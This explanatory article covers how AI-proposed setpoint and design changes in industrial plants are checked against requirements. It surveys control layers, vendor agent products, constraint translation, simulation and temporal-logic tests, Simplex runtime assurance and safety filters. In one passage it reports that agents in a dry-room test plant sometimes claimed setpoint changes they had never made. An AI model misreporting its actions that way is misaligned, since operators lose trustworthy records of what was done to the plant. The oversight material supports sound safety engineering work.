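# AI-proposed parameter changes in industrial software: how they are checked against requirements

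## What the software does and where it sits in a plant or design office

An AI-proposed parameter change is a new value that artificial intelligence suggests for a parameter, one of the numbers engineers and operators set in a plant or a product. A parameter may be the temperature at which a reactor runs, the gain of a controller (how strongly it reacts to an error) or the thickness of a pipe wall. Before a person or system applies the new value, it must be checked against what the plant or product must do and must never do. Makers now offer power stations, waterworks and chemical plants software that suggests such changes. In these plants, a wrong value can injure people or cut off a supply.

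*Narrow and Deep* (2026) describes a test plant that supplies very dry air to a chamber, as industrial dry rooms require. About two-thirds of the dried air passes a chilled-water coil, four 2.5 kW electric heaters and a humidifier on its way to the chamber. A language-model agent, meaning a large language model that can call tools, can change the plant's setpoints, the values at which controllers hold measurements such as air temperature. If the agent proposes a supply-air setpoint of 21 °C instead of 22 °C and the plant's software accepts it, the controllers take more cooling from the coil or less heat from the heaters, and colder air flows into the chamber.

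A change in a design program stays on the computer for much longer. The agent in *AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (2026) edits the geometry of a stent, a mesh tube that holds open a narrowed blood vessel. Changing an angle in the design file reshapes the crowns, the bends between the stent's struts. In two runs, the agent's best designs lowered the simulated strain in the crowns by 26% and 32%. Unlike in the dry room, engineers have time to build a prototype, test it and reject the design before a manufacturer makes stents to the new drawing.

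### The layers of industrial control

How a proposed parameter change can affect a plant depends on where it enters the control system. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, describes operational technology as computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. Its basic unit is the control loop. A sensor measures a quantity such as temperature, a controller compares the reading with the setpoint and calculates a correction, and an actuator such as a valve or motor applies it. The cycle then repeats, taking anywhere from milliseconds to minutes each time. One loop can also supply the setpoint of another. Operators watch the loops on screens, where they can also change setpoints and controller gains.

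Supervisory software sits above the control loops. Within one site, such as a refinery, it is usually a distributed control system, whose central server sends setpoints to the local controllers and collects data from them. Operators use supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) for pipelines, power grids and other assets spread over a wide area. In one NIST example, a SCADA control centre polls its field devices every 5 or 60 seconds and sends them new setpoints when needed. AI software with permission to write at this level can change the process through the existing connections between the supervisory server and the valves, without new valves or wiring.

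Engineers often sort these layers by the Purdue model, a scheme of numbered levels. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* uses the model to list where AI appears or could appear. The US and Australian cyber-security agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, published it with partners from other countries in December 2025.

| Purdue level | Equipment | Example uses of AI |
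|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Source of data for training models |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state |
| 2 | Supervision of one process or line: SCADA, distributed control systems, operator screens | Models that spot early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
| 3 | Supervision of the whole site, including archives of plant data | Maintenance forecasts and recommendations to operators |
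| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and AI agents for business processes and data analysis |

The basic control system keeps a process at its setpoints. Hazardous plants add a safety instrumented system, with sensors, logic and actuators that bring the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a preset threshold. For example, if the basic control system holds a reactor at 80 °C, the safety instrumented system might do nothing for years and then shut off the feed when the temperature reaches 95 °C.

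The basic control system and the safety system have different jobs. The British safety regulator HSE points out in *Functional safety* that basic control systems normally serve flexible operation and maximum production rather than accident prevention, yet their failure can often lead to accidents. If both systems relied on one temperature sensor and it read 20 degrees low, the controller would overheat the reactor while the safety logic received the same false reading. The 61508 Association (2017), in guidance for plant owners on the international standard IEC 61511, cites this kind of shared failure as a reason to separate the systems, along with systematic failures such as a design mistake that affects both.

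Separating control and safety functions used to mean running them on separate hardware with no connection. Some newer products combine the two and let them exchange data, although the safety part must still comply with IEC 61511, as NIST notes. As long as the separation holds, software that writes AI proposals to the basic control system can change the 80 but not the 95.

### Requirements, constraints and the checker

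A requirement is a statement of what a plant or product must do or must never do, for example "the chamber must stay dry" or "the stent must not crack". A computer cannot test such a statement directly, so somebody has to translate it into a constraint, which is a form that a computer can test. Examples are humidity below a stated value, or strain below a stated value under a stated load. An automatic check does not cover a requirement that nobody has translated.

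The checker is the software that accepts or refuses a proposal, and it is separate from the AI that makes the proposal, even when one supplier sells both. In the dry-room plant described in *Narrow and Deep*, the checker is fixed code that every command from the agent must pass through. It tests whether the setpoint is on the list of those the agent may change, whether the new value is in the permitted range, and whether a person has recently written a value to the plant. It then applies the plant's existing limits on automated changes: absolute bounds, a maximum step, maximum totals per hour and overall, and a waiting time between changes. These tests cover the permission, size and timing of a change, but they do not forecast the humidity in the chamber.

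Requirements also differ by the stage at which they apply. Before construction, a design requirement might be that a vessel must withstand 10 bar, and the wall thickness is a parameter that a designer or an AI can still vary. Once the vessel is installed, the wall thickness is fixed and the adjustable parameter is the pressure, which might have an operating limit of 8 bar. Together, such limits define the operating envelope, the set of conditions under which the plant is allowed to run. If a proposed change would bring the pressure to a predicted 7.5 bar, the margin (the distance between the predicted value and the limit) is 0.5 bar.

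Operating limits come from the design but may later have to change. If corrosion thins a vessel's wall, for example, the plant may have to lower its pressure limit to 7 bar. A checker that still used the old limit would then accept pressures that the vessel should no longer carry. Operators adjust setpoints within the limits during a normal shift, but plants put changes to the limits themselves, like changes to equipment and procedures, through a formal review called management of change. Permission to propose a pressure setpoint should therefore not automatically let software propose a new limit.

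### From advice to action

In the most cautious arrangement, the software only displays a suggestion, and the operator types the new value into the control system if it seems right. In a less cautious one, the software writes the change to the controller after the operator approves it. Both are advisory mode, since a person decides on each proposal. In closed-loop mode, the software applies every proposal that the checker accepts, without human approval. Checks that would otherwise depend on the operator's judgement then depend on limits like those on the dry-room plant.

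The term "closed loop" can mislead because control engineers and NIST already use it for any control in which the output feeds back to the input, as in a household thermostat. A plant can have thousands of such loops while its AI remains in advisory mode.

How often a parameter must change limits the choice of mode. Nobody can approve a correction every few milliseconds, so fast loops have run automatically for decades. Advisory mode suits parameters that change more slowly, such as a setpoint that an operator adjusts a few times in a shift or a gain that an engineer retunes once a year. Automatic operation carries less immediate risk in a design office. The agent in *AI agents can redesign engineering parts* tried a series of stent designs and chose the best one itself, and a bad design only wasted computing time.

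### The kinds of AI that make proposals

Many proposals come from a fitted model combined with an optimiser. The model is a formula or neural network that engineers have fitted to past data so that it predicts, for example, energy use from temperatures and flows. The optimiser is a search program that tries many parameter values on the model and returns the best one that satisfies the constraints. In design work, the model is often a surrogate model, a fast approximation fitted to the results of a slow simulation. A full simulation of the air around a car body can take hours, while a surrogate gives a result almost at once.

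Surrogates give up accuracy for that speed. Ilya Tolchinsky, who leads AI products at the simulation company Synopsys, told the French trade publication LeMagIT in *Chez ANSYS, les agents IA automatisent aussi les processus de simulation* that for now only interpolation within a well-defined range of designs works, given plenty of examples. He said nothing yet learns the physics and applies it to a completely different design. One compromise is to start the full simulation from the surrogate's first guess at the flow, which he said is ten times faster than running the simulation alone. An optimiser will search wherever its constraints allow, including regions where the surrogate has seen no examples and predicts poorly.

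Reinforcement learning produces a rule for choosing actions, which engineers call a policy. The learning program tries actions, usually in a simulator, receives a score for each result and adjusts the policy towards higher scores. Once trained, the policy converts measurements directly into new settings, without running a search for each decision. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) cites work on controlling polymerisation and crystallisation, in which a setting early in a batch affects the product hours later. A policy gives no reasons for its settings, so an engineer who wants to know why it chose a particular flow rate has to work that out separately.

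Language-model agents work from text. They can read a procedure or an alarm list, call a simulator, and explain each proposal in plain language. CISA and ASD's ACSC point out that developers usually build in some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers. The explanation can also be wrong. *Evaluating LLMs as Interpretable Controllers for Dynamical Systems* (2026) gives several models' plans for an enclosure at 25 °C with a setpoint of 20 °C. Mistral-7B and Qwen-3 14B turned on the fan, but Phi-4 Mini, a small model, turned the heater fully on "to reduce temperature". The example is weak evidence about far stronger models, but it shows why a proposal needs checking even when its explanation is fluent.

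These kinds can be combined. A language-model agent may call an optimiser, which may use a surrogate, and the number that reaches the checker does not show which part introduced any error.

### What the makers offered in 2026

The products of 2026 differ in how far they go from prediction to action. The makers' documents are the best guide to what each product is meant to do, but they are weaker evidence of how well it works.

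Emerson sells the Ovation control system to power and water companies. *Ovation Loop Performance Monitor Agent*, a data sheet, describes an agent that recommends changes to control loops. The agent searches loop histories for oscillation, sluggishness and similar faults, ranks the worst loops, and proposes new gains along with prerequisites and cautions. It also flags cases where the real cause is upstream or in a faulty instrument, and retuning would only cover up the fault. The plant must supply its control philosophy and design data before the agent can work. Emerson calls the agent "advisory-only by design, with no writes to the controller". The press release announcing this and four other agents for launch in the autumn (Emerson, 2026) describes agents more loosely as "taking action with human approval", so the data sheet is the better guide on this point.

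Honeywell's Experion Operations Assistant predicts alarm incidents and recommends actions to operators. Honeywell (2026) put it on sale in March, after pilots with Chevron, TotalEnergies and others in which it gave warning an average of 5 to 10 minutes before an alarm incident would have happened. The announcement doesn't give the number of false warnings or missed incidents, so the average is hard to interpret. According to the earlier brochure *Experion Operations Assistant*, an expert or senior operator approves the analysis and recommended action before the operator at the panel receives them.

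Both companies run language models inside the control system's network, at about level 2 of the Purdue model. Months earlier, CISA and ASD's ACSC had described language models as typical of levels 4 and 5.

Honeywell (2026) says that Experion Cognition, introduced in June, makes "automated decisions" and has agents that resolve abnormal situations on the operator's behalf. The company demonstrated the platform live, as a proof of concept, at Borouge International's petrochemical complex in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi, and planned to start selling it in the third quarter. Honeywell does not state in the announcement which parameters the agents may change, or by how much, and an outside assessor would need both facts first.

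Ansys, the simulation software that Synopsys owns, covers the design office. With the release that Synopsys (2026) launched in March came several tools at different stages:

- Mesh Agent recommends. It suggests repairs when the software fails to divide a part into the small elements that a simulation needs, and Synopsys offers it for exploratory use.
- Discovery Validation Agent warns of mistakes in the set-up of a simulation. It was still in early trials with customers.
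- GeomAI generates new shapes from reference designs, for engineers to validate later.
- optiSLang, an optimiser, can use surrogate models to search for better parameter values.

In July, Synopsys (2026) showed an autonomous agent that sets up simulations of electronics cooling and processes the results. Customers were evaluating it, and Synopsys planned to make it available in the second half of the year.

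Such an agent affects the test that a design has to pass, though it never touches a physical plant. The fineness of the mesh affects the result, and a mesh too coarse at a sharp corner can make a weak part look strong. LeMagIT reported that engineers still had to validate the set-up steps that Mesh Agent helps with, and that customers had not yet deployed these agents widely.

In October 2026 the trade magazine Chemical Processing reported that Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and Hewlett Packard Enterprise were developing agents to "recommend or initiate corrective actions" in plants, with personnel in control of "critical decisions". The article does not specify who will determine which decisions are critical.

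## How a proposal is tested against requirements

### From an engineer's sentence to a constraint

An engineer might write that "the reactor must not overheat". To turn this requirement into a constraint, somebody has to choose a measurement, a limit and a period. The measurement could be the temperature in the middle of the vessel or at its outlet, the limit could be 90 °C, and the period could include start-up or cover only normal running. The constraint might then be "the temperature in the middle of the vessel stays below 90 °C whenever the vessel contains feed". Any of these choices can be wrong, even if a computer tests the constraint precisely.

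Some constraints already exist in a plant's control programs. In *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026) copied a filling station's interlocks (rules that block unsafe actions) from its controller's program. For their other examples, including a mixing tank and a safety door, they had to write the rules themselves.

Engineers also need to be able to review the rules. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026), a framework for checking industrial advice from language models, puts them in a plant profile with a version number. The profile holds a map of the plant and its operating states, its safety case and its procedures. The software that applies the profile is meant to stay the same from plant to plant, so a reviewer can concentrate on the rules.

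Language models could do some of the translation. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) had six models turn 15 plain-language requirements into formulas. They paired each formula with a plain-language explanation, because the person who knows what a requirement means often can't read the formula. The explanation only helps if it matches the formula, and a model that mistranslates a requirement may describe what the engineer wanted instead of the formula it produced.

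According to *ReasonSTL* (2026), most work on translating requirements into formulas has dealt with true-or-false statements and left out measured signals, physical units and numerical thresholds. Industrial constraints consist largely of these. A formula with the right structure but 90 °F in place of 90 °C would set a reactor's temperature limit at 32 °C.

### Tests that need no model of the plant

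It makes sense to start with the tests that take the least computation, since a proposal that fails one of them doesn't need to be simulated. As in the dry-room plant, these tests check whether the AI is allowed to change the parameter at all and whether the new value is in range. Both need only the proposal and a few stored numbers.

Limits on step size, rate and cumulative change also need a record of earlier changes. If a setpoint may move by at most 1 °C at a time, ten changes of 1 °C within ten minutes would each pass, but together they would move it by 10 °C. A rate limit of 2 °C per hour would slow the movement, and a cumulative limit would stop it after a total change of 3 °C. No single test can establish whether such limits guarantee safety over a long series of changes, which is a mathematical question.

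The dry-room plant in *Narrow and Deep* shows how these limits interact. In one task, the agent could set the supply air anywhere between 15 and 21 °C. The chamber warms by 0.15 to 0.2 °C for each degree of supply air, so the full range allowed a rise of about 1 °C. The cumulative limit of 3 °C cut this to about 0.5 °C, half what an engineer would expect from the permitted range alone.

A checker can also reduce a change instead of rejecting it. *From Intents to Actions* (2026), which concerns telecom networks, describes an adaptor that limits each change to the smallest of these values: the proposed step, the maximum step, the remaining change budget, and the distance to each end of the range. If an agent proposed a change of 8 °C, the maximum step were 5 °C and the remaining budget were 3 °C, the change would be 3 °C. This lets the process continue, but it can do harm when changes depend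 on each other. If an AI proposes more heat and more coolant together and the checker reduces only the coolant change, the result is a new combination that nobody has assessed.

### Relations between variables

Whether a change is safe often depends on the state of other equipment. In one example from Taukoor and colleagues, an operator types "set machine speed to 100 RPM". The machine has a light curtain, a row of light beams that detects a person reaching in. The checker should allow the command if the curtain is clear and refuse it if something is blocking a beam, even though 100 RPM is in range in both cases. A command to open the inlet valve of the mixing tank is acceptable when the tank is 50% full but not when it is 96% full.

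No checker can make such decisions from the text of the command alone. The text is identical in both states, so a checker that uses only the text will give the same answer in both and be wrong in one. Guessing at random is no better, because it also gets one of the two cases right on average.

The researchers tested this on four openly available language models with 7 to 24 billion parameters. They used 15 commands, each paired with one safe and one unsafe machine state, and counted a pair as solved only if the model judged both states correctly. Given only the text, one model allowed everything and another refused everything. Adding the interlock rules without the current readings made no real difference. Given both the rules and the readings, the models solved 13, 11, 4 and 0 of the 15 pairs.

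An ordinary program that applied the rules got all 15 right, but the same rules had defined the correct answers. The test was small and the models were far from the strongest available, so the scores are weak evidence about language models in general. The argument about missing information applies to any model, however capable, because a checker needs current readings from a reliable source.

Whether a proposal passes can depend as much on the operating mode, the available evidence and the AI's authority as on plant measurements. In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) simulated a hypothetical chemical plant in which a reactor feeds a distillation column and language-model agents respond to faults. One of their checkers refuses setpoint changes after an emergency shutdown. In other modes, it requires the agent to cite evidence from a protected record of measurements rather than its own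 diagnosis. The agent must also confirm, for example, that the control loop is in automatic operation and that somebody has verified its sensor.

That checker follows the framework of Misra and colleagues, which rejects a proposal that fails any essential test, however well it does on the rest. If the test scores were averaged instead, a large energy saving could make up for a missing permission. The framework ranks proposals by usefulness only after they have passed every other test. It also counts "hold", "verify" and "escalate" as valid answers, so an agent can pass without proposing a change.

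### Simulating the response

A change can satisfy every rule when it is made and still cause trouble later. In one scenario from Vyas and Mercangöz, a drum that collects liquid from the top of the column was leaking. The agent lowered the drum's level setpoint to a value within its permitted range. The controller then drew off more liquid to reach the lower level, so the drum ran down faster. The plant shut down after about 23 minutes, compared with about 46 minutes when no agent intervened. A simulation that includes the leak can catch this mistake, which a range test would miss.

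For a simulation test, the checker starts a model of the plant from its current state, applies the proposed change and examines the predicted behaviour. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Action*, list what their checker looks for:

- whether the plant stays within its interlocks and operating envelope
- how long it takes to recover
- how far measurements overshoot their setpoints, how long they take to settle, and how large an error remains
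- whether valves and pumps would have to move too fast, too far or too often

A failed proposal goes back to the agent with the reasons it failed. If the agent finds no acceptable plan in the time available, a separate safety system takes over.

One of the checkers in *OperAItor* simulates 30 minutes with the change and 30 minutes without it. It measures each variable's margin from its protective limit on a scale where 1 is the normal operating value and 0 is the limit, so it can compare temperatures with pressures. It then finds the smallest margin that any variable reaches in each simulation. The checker rejects the proposal if a variable crosses its limit, or if the smallest margin is more than 0.2 lower with the change than without it.

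When the plant is heading for a shutdown anyway, that rule makes the checker refuse even a proposal that would delay the shutdown by ten minutes, because the proposal still crosses a limit. Another checker in the same study ranks the options and can apply the one that delays the shutdown longest. The extra minutes could help operators, but the checker would be applying a change that it predicts will still cross a limit. A plant's engineers should choose between these policies in advance.

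The simulation also has to run long enough to show delayed effects. The dry-room chamber responds to a change of supply air with a time constant of about three hours, so a 30-minute simulation would show only about 15% of its eventual response. In the framework of Misra and colleagues, the plant profile or the checker's settings fix the length of the simulation, so the AI under test can't shorten it to leave out a delayed effect.

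Simulation also takes time. With GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, decisions in *OperAItor* took an average of 28 seconds with the rule-based checks and 99 seconds with the simulation added, including the language model's working time. The researchers paused the simulated plant during each decision, but a real plant would keep changing while the checker ran.

### Signal temporal logic and robustness

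A simulation produces curves, and the checker needs an exact way to compare them with a requirement. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for stating requirements on behaviour over time. Its basic statements compare a measured quantity with a number, as in "T is below 90", and operators such as "always" and "eventually" state when the comparison must hold. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) explains that "eventually" can be limited to a time window, and that "until" requires one condition to hold up to the moment another becomes true.

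Besides a yes or no, STL gives a robustness value, which measures how comfortably a curve meets a requirement or how badly it misses. *Optimizing Demonstrated Robot Manipulation Skills for Temporal Logic Constraints* (2022) sets out the usual rules, which build the value up from the simplest statements:

| Statement | Robustness value |
|---|---|
| T is below L at time t | L − T(t) |
| not A | the value of A with its sign reversed |
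| A and B | the smaller of the two values |
| A or B | the larger of the two values |
| always A, during an interval | the minimum value of A in the interval |
| eventually A, during an interval | the maximum value of A in the interval |

For "temperature always stays below L", the robustness is the minimum over time of L − T(t), which is the margin at the worst moment. The curve meets the requirement if this value is positive and violates it if the value is negative. If the limit is 90 °C and the temperature peaks at 86 °C, the robustness is 4 °C.

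The operators can be nested. For example, the requirement "within 40 minutes, the temperature comes within 1 °C of its setpoint and stays there for 10 minutes" becomes, in STL, "eventually, within 40 minutes, always, for the next 10 minutes, the error is below 1 °C". For each starting time in the 40 minutes, the checker finds the largest error in the following 10 minutes and subtracts it from 1 °C. The robustness is the largest of these results.

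Using a single number has drawbacks. The value for "A and B" is the smaller of the two individual values, which makes little sense if one is in degrees and the other in bar, unless somebody scales them first, as in *OperAItor*. The standard value also doesn't measure timing. A valve that closes one second before its deadline might have a comfortable margin in position but almost none in time. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) compares several measures of robustness in time as well as in value.

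Predictions are also uncertain. *Uncertainty-Aware Signal Temporal Logic Inference* (2021) replaces the single predicted curve with a band and calculates the robustness of the worst curve inside it. For an upper temperature limit, if the true temperature could be up to 1.5 °C above the prediction, the worst-case robustness is the ordinary value minus 1.5 °C.

### A worked example

A hypothetical reactor has a temperature limit of 90 °C and a setpoint of 80 °C. The AI proposes raising the setpoint to 88 °C to speed up the reaction. The setpoint's permitted range goes up to 90 °C, so the proposal passes the range test.

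The temperature will not move smoothly to 88 °C and stop. Suppose the reactor and its controller behave like a second-order system, the simplest textbook model of something that can overshoot and oscillate. Its damping ratio, written ζ, describes how quickly the oscillation dies away. At 0 the temperature would swing for ever, and at 1 it would not overshoot at all. In between, the overshoot as a fraction of the step is

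exp(−πζ / √(1 − ζ²)).

For a damping ratio of 0.4, the overshoot is 0.254 of the step. How fast the reactor responds affects when the peak arrives but not how high it is. A step of 8 °C therefore overshoots by 2.03 °C and peaks at 90.03 °C. The robustness is −0.03 °C, so the proposal fails the simulation test. The temperature exceeds the limit so briefly that a simulation that stored only one value a minute could miss it.

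The AI could instead propose two steps of 4 °C and let the temperature settle at 84 °C in between. The second step overshoots by 1.02 °C, so the temperature peaks at 89.02 °C, which is 0.98 °C below the limit. The wait is necessary because if the second step followed almost at once, the reactor would respond much as it does to a single step of 8 °C.

The margin of 0.98 °C is accurate only if the sensor and the model are both perfect. If the engineers reserve 1.5 °C for errors in both, the predicted temperature has to stay below 88.5 °C, and the two steps of 4 °C fail. Lowering the target to 87 °C isn't enough on its own, because a single step of 7 °C peaks at 88.78 °C. Two steps of 3.5 °C peak at 87.89 °C and pass.

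| Proposed change | Predicted peak | Robustness | Robustness after the 1.5 °C reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 to 88 °C in one step | 90.03 °C | −0.03 °C | −1.53 °C |
| 80 to 84 to 88 °C | 89.02 °C | 0.98 °C | −0.52 °C |
| 80 to 87 °C in one step | 88.78 °C | 1.22 °C | −0.28 °C |
| 80 to 83.5 to 87 °C | 87.89 °C | 2.11 °C | 0.61 °C |

The check in *OperAItor*, which compares a proposal with taking no action, would reject even the last proposal. If 80 °C is the normal value and 90 °C the limit, the scaled margin is 1 with no action and 0.21 at a peak of 87.89 °C. This drop of 0.79 is almost four times what the check allows. The rule suits a plant recovering from a fault, where a move towards a limit is usually a bad sign, but an optimiser that raises the temperature on purpose needs a different rule.

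### Comparing the plant with the prediction

The last test comes after the change. The simplest version is to read the setpoint back from the controller, which catches a failed write. The checker in the dry-room plant does this before it records the command. The record matters because the plant's agents sometimes reported changes they had never made. But a correct read-back doesn't show that the reactor is responding as predicted.

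The checker has to compare the measured curve with the simulated one. The two-step plan lets it do this after the first step, while the change can still be stopped. For the step from 80 to 83.5 °C, the model predicts a peak of 84.39 °C. Suppose the temperature actually reaches 85.25 °C. The overshoot is then 50% of the step instead of the predicted 25%, and an equal second step would peak at about 88.75 °C. That exceeds the 88.5 °C limit that remains after subtracting the reserve, so the checker should withhold the second step until somebody has found out why the overshoot was larger than predicted. The cause may be a wrong model or a disturbance that happened at the same time.

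Monitoring software has to tolerate some deviation after a change, or it would raise an alarm each time. After an approved action, Vyas and colleagues' system treats expected deviations as new faults only if they violate a hard safety limit. This avoids false alarms, but a real fault that begins during the same period may take longer to notice. In slow plants the comparison can take hours, and an AI that proposes its next change after ten minutes will do so before the effect of the last one is clear.

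### How a correct checker can pass a bad proposal

All these tests can work as designed and still let through a change that harms the plant. Vyas and Mercangöz acknowledge that their rule-based checks establish that a proposal complies with a written policy, not that the policy is correct.

One possibility is that nobody wrote the requirement down. In the invented reactor, 87 °C might keep the vessel safe but ruin the catalyst within a month, and no constraint would rule it out. The missing constraint may also concern a different part of the plant. In one *OperAItor* scenario, agents responded to a failing hydrogen vent by repeatedly reducing production and changing the pressure setpoint. About four hours into the simulation, after the vent had recovered, the level in the drum at the top of the distillation column fell too low and the plant shut down. A checker with constraints only on the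 reactor would not have tested the drum level. In design work, a search through thousands of variants is more likely than an engineer who tries five to produce one that meets every written constraint but violates an unwritten requirement.

A drifting sensor causes a different failure, because the checker then tests the wrong temperature. If the reactor's sensor reads 3 °C low, the plan to reach 87 °C in two steps still passes, but the true temperature settles at 90 °C and peaks at 90.89 °C. Comparing that sensor's readings with the prediction doesn't reveal the problem, because the readings follow the predicted curve.

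Other measurements can expose the error. When Vyas and Mercangöz made a pressure sensor suddenly read low, their monitoring software detected within a minute that the sensor's readings no longer fitted the rest. Slow changes are harder to detect, and the same software took 8.5 minutes to confirm a gradual loss of capacity in a vent valve. When the false pressure reading was not corrected, it eventually caused a high liquid level in the distillation column, far from the faulty sensor, which shut down the simulated plant.

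Recording which sensors people trust without verification also helps. The operators of the dry-room plant know that one humidity transmitter reads high, so they don't base judgements on it. The knowledge base described in *Narrow and Deep* links each unverified assumption to the calculations that use it. For example, two assumptions about flow sensors affect six calculated quantities. If one of the sensors proves wrong, engineers can see which results to recalculate.

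The plant model can become outdated too. Deposits build up, valves wear and engineers retune controllers, but the model often stays the same. If the invented reactor's damping ratio has fallen from 0.4 to 0.2, the overshoot is 53% of the step. The two steps of 4 °C, which passed by 0.98 °C when there was no reserve, would then peak at 90.11 °C, above the limit. The safer plan to reach 87 °C would peak at 88.84 °C, still below the limit because the engineers kept a reserve.

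That reserve can cover either error but not always both. If the sensor reads 1.5 °C low, the true peak of the safer plan would be 89.39 °C. If the damping is also lower, the peak would be 90.34 °C. Engineers who set aside 1.5 °C for sensor and model error together therefore need to be fairly sure that the two won't reach their worst values at once.

Studies that test checkers in simulation tend to understate this problem. In *OperAItor*, the checker's model is an exact copy of the simulated plant, so its predictions cannot be out of date. Vyas and colleagues point out that their simulation can test a proposal only against faults that somebody has already modelled. They also note that use on a real plant would require allowances for model error, such as regular recalibration or bands around the predictions.

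A failure may be hardest to detect when the reason for a limit has been lost. Suppose the original engineers chose a maximum of 90 °C because the solvent in the reactor boiled at 95 °C. Years later, the plant switches to a solvent that boils at 86 °C. The engineers who review the switch find "maximum 90 °C" in the checker with no explanation, assume that it protects the vessel, and leave it unchanged. The checker then approves a proposal to run at 87 °C, and the solvent boils even though the sensor is correct, the model is accurate and the margin below the limit is comfortable.

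Someone who sees no reason for a limit may just as easily make the opposite mistake, concluding that it is overcautious and raising it. Misra and colleagues recommend that the source and rationale of every rule in a plant profile be traceable. For the reactor, this could be one line beside the limit: "90 °C, 5 °C below the boiling point of the solvent; review if the solvent changes."

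## What can be proved, and under which assumptions

The tests in the last section judge one proposal at a time, and a plant in closed-loop mode may receive thousands. For several arrangements, control theorists have proved that the plant will stay within its constraints however many proposals the AI makes and however bad they are. The proofs assume nothing about the AI, so engineers can use an AI they neither trust nor understand. But they have to trust something else, such as a model of the plant or a backup controller.

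Most demonstrations so far have used robots, aircraft and small simulated systems, so applying these results to a chemical plant takes some extrapolation. The reactor figures below are again invented.

### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha's 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* describes the Simplex architecture. Crenshaw (2008) summarises it as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. An unverified advanced controller normally runs the plant, while a baseline controller, simple enough to verify, stands by. A verified decision module chooses between them.

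*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) introduces the idea with sorting. A computer can quickly check that a list is in order, so it can run a fast, unverified sorting program and fall back on a slow, verified one if the result is wrong or late. Control is harder because often nobody can tell whether a command is the right one. The decision module therefore tests whether the baseline controller could still rescue the plant after the command, which is easier to check.

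*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines the terms. A state of the plant is admissible if it satisfies every constraint. The recoverable set R contains the admissible states from which the baseline controller can keep the plant in R for ever. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

1. Measure the state x and receive a command from the advanced controller.
2. Work out whether the plant could leave R before the next check.
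3. If it could not, apply the command. If it could, switch to the baseline controller.

The theorem is that if x(0) ∈ R, then x(t) ∈ R for every later time t. This holds because the switch always happens while the plant is still in R, and by definition the baseline controller then keeps it there.

R depends on more than temperature. A reactor at 87 °C and steady may be recoverable when one at 85 °C and heating fast is not. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes a common way to calculate R as an ellipsoid, the states for which xᵀPx < 1, where the matrix P comes from an analysis of the baseline controller. Suppose that for the reactor this works out as

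((T − 80) / 8)² + r² < 1,

where r is the rate of heating in °C per minute. At 84 °C and 0.5 °C per minute the left side is 0.5, so the reactor is recoverable. At 86 °C and 0.8 °C per minute it is 1.2, and the decision module should have switched some time ago. To switch in time, the module uses a smaller set, reduced by the furthest the state can move between two checks.

Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller was new and complex, while its secondary controller used 747 control laws that had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range the secondary controller can handle.

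In a plant, the assumption most likely to fail is that the equipment still behaves as it did when engineers calculated R. If deposits on the cooling jacket halve the cooling, the baseline controller can no longer rescue the reactor from every state on the list. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) adds a monitor that estimates how far the plant's behaviour has departed from the model. When the estimate passes a threshold, the system switches to a more robust baseline controller, even if the plant is well inside R. The proof still requires a known upper bound on the departure and assumes that sensors and actuators never fail, so it does not cover a sticking cooling valve, an ordinary event in a plant.

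Verifying the baseline controller can also be too hard. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that verification with checks made while the system runs. It proved that groups of simulated F-16 aircraft would not collide, even though the neural networks flying them sometimes gave unsafe commands.

A third difficulty is that calculated regions tend to be much smaller than the true ones, so the decision module interrupts the AI more often than necessary. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) enlarge the region in two stages. They first prove that a small core region is safe. They then calculate where the system could go from states further out, and add the states from which every possible path leads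 into the core. They also keep several baseline controllers, since one may recover from states where another cannot.

The robot stayed safe under injected faults and when driven by a controller trained to imitate examples. The decision module took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst. A plant that responds over minutes or hours allows far more time, but the robot's calculation tracked only two quantities, sideways error and heading error. A distillation column has many more, and the work of certifying a region generally grows steeply with the number of quantities.

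A region calculated for the reactor leaves out the column next to it, which is a further problem in large plants. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) uses contracts to handle connected components. For instance, the reactor's controllers might guarantee an outlet pressure within a stated range, provided that the column accepts a stated flow.

### Safety filters

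Simplex hands over all control or none. A safety filter leaves the AI in charge and changes its action only as much as safety requires. One kind uses a control barrier function, a function h(x) that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. At each moment the filter chooses the permitted action u that is closest to the AI's proposed action and satisfies, in the simplest version,

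dh/dt ≥ −α h(x),

where α is a positive number that the engineer picks. The condition lets the plant approach the boundary, but ever more slowly as it gets closer. If h starts positive and the filter can always find such an action, then h(x(t)) ≥ h(x(0)) e^(−αt), which never reaches zero.

For the reactor, h could be 90 − T. With α = 0.1 per minute, the temperature may rise by at most 1 °C per minute at 80 °C and 0.2 °C per minute at 88 °C. If the AI's action would heat the reactor by 0.5 °C per minute at 88 °C, the filter turns the heating down until the rate is 0.2 °C per minute.

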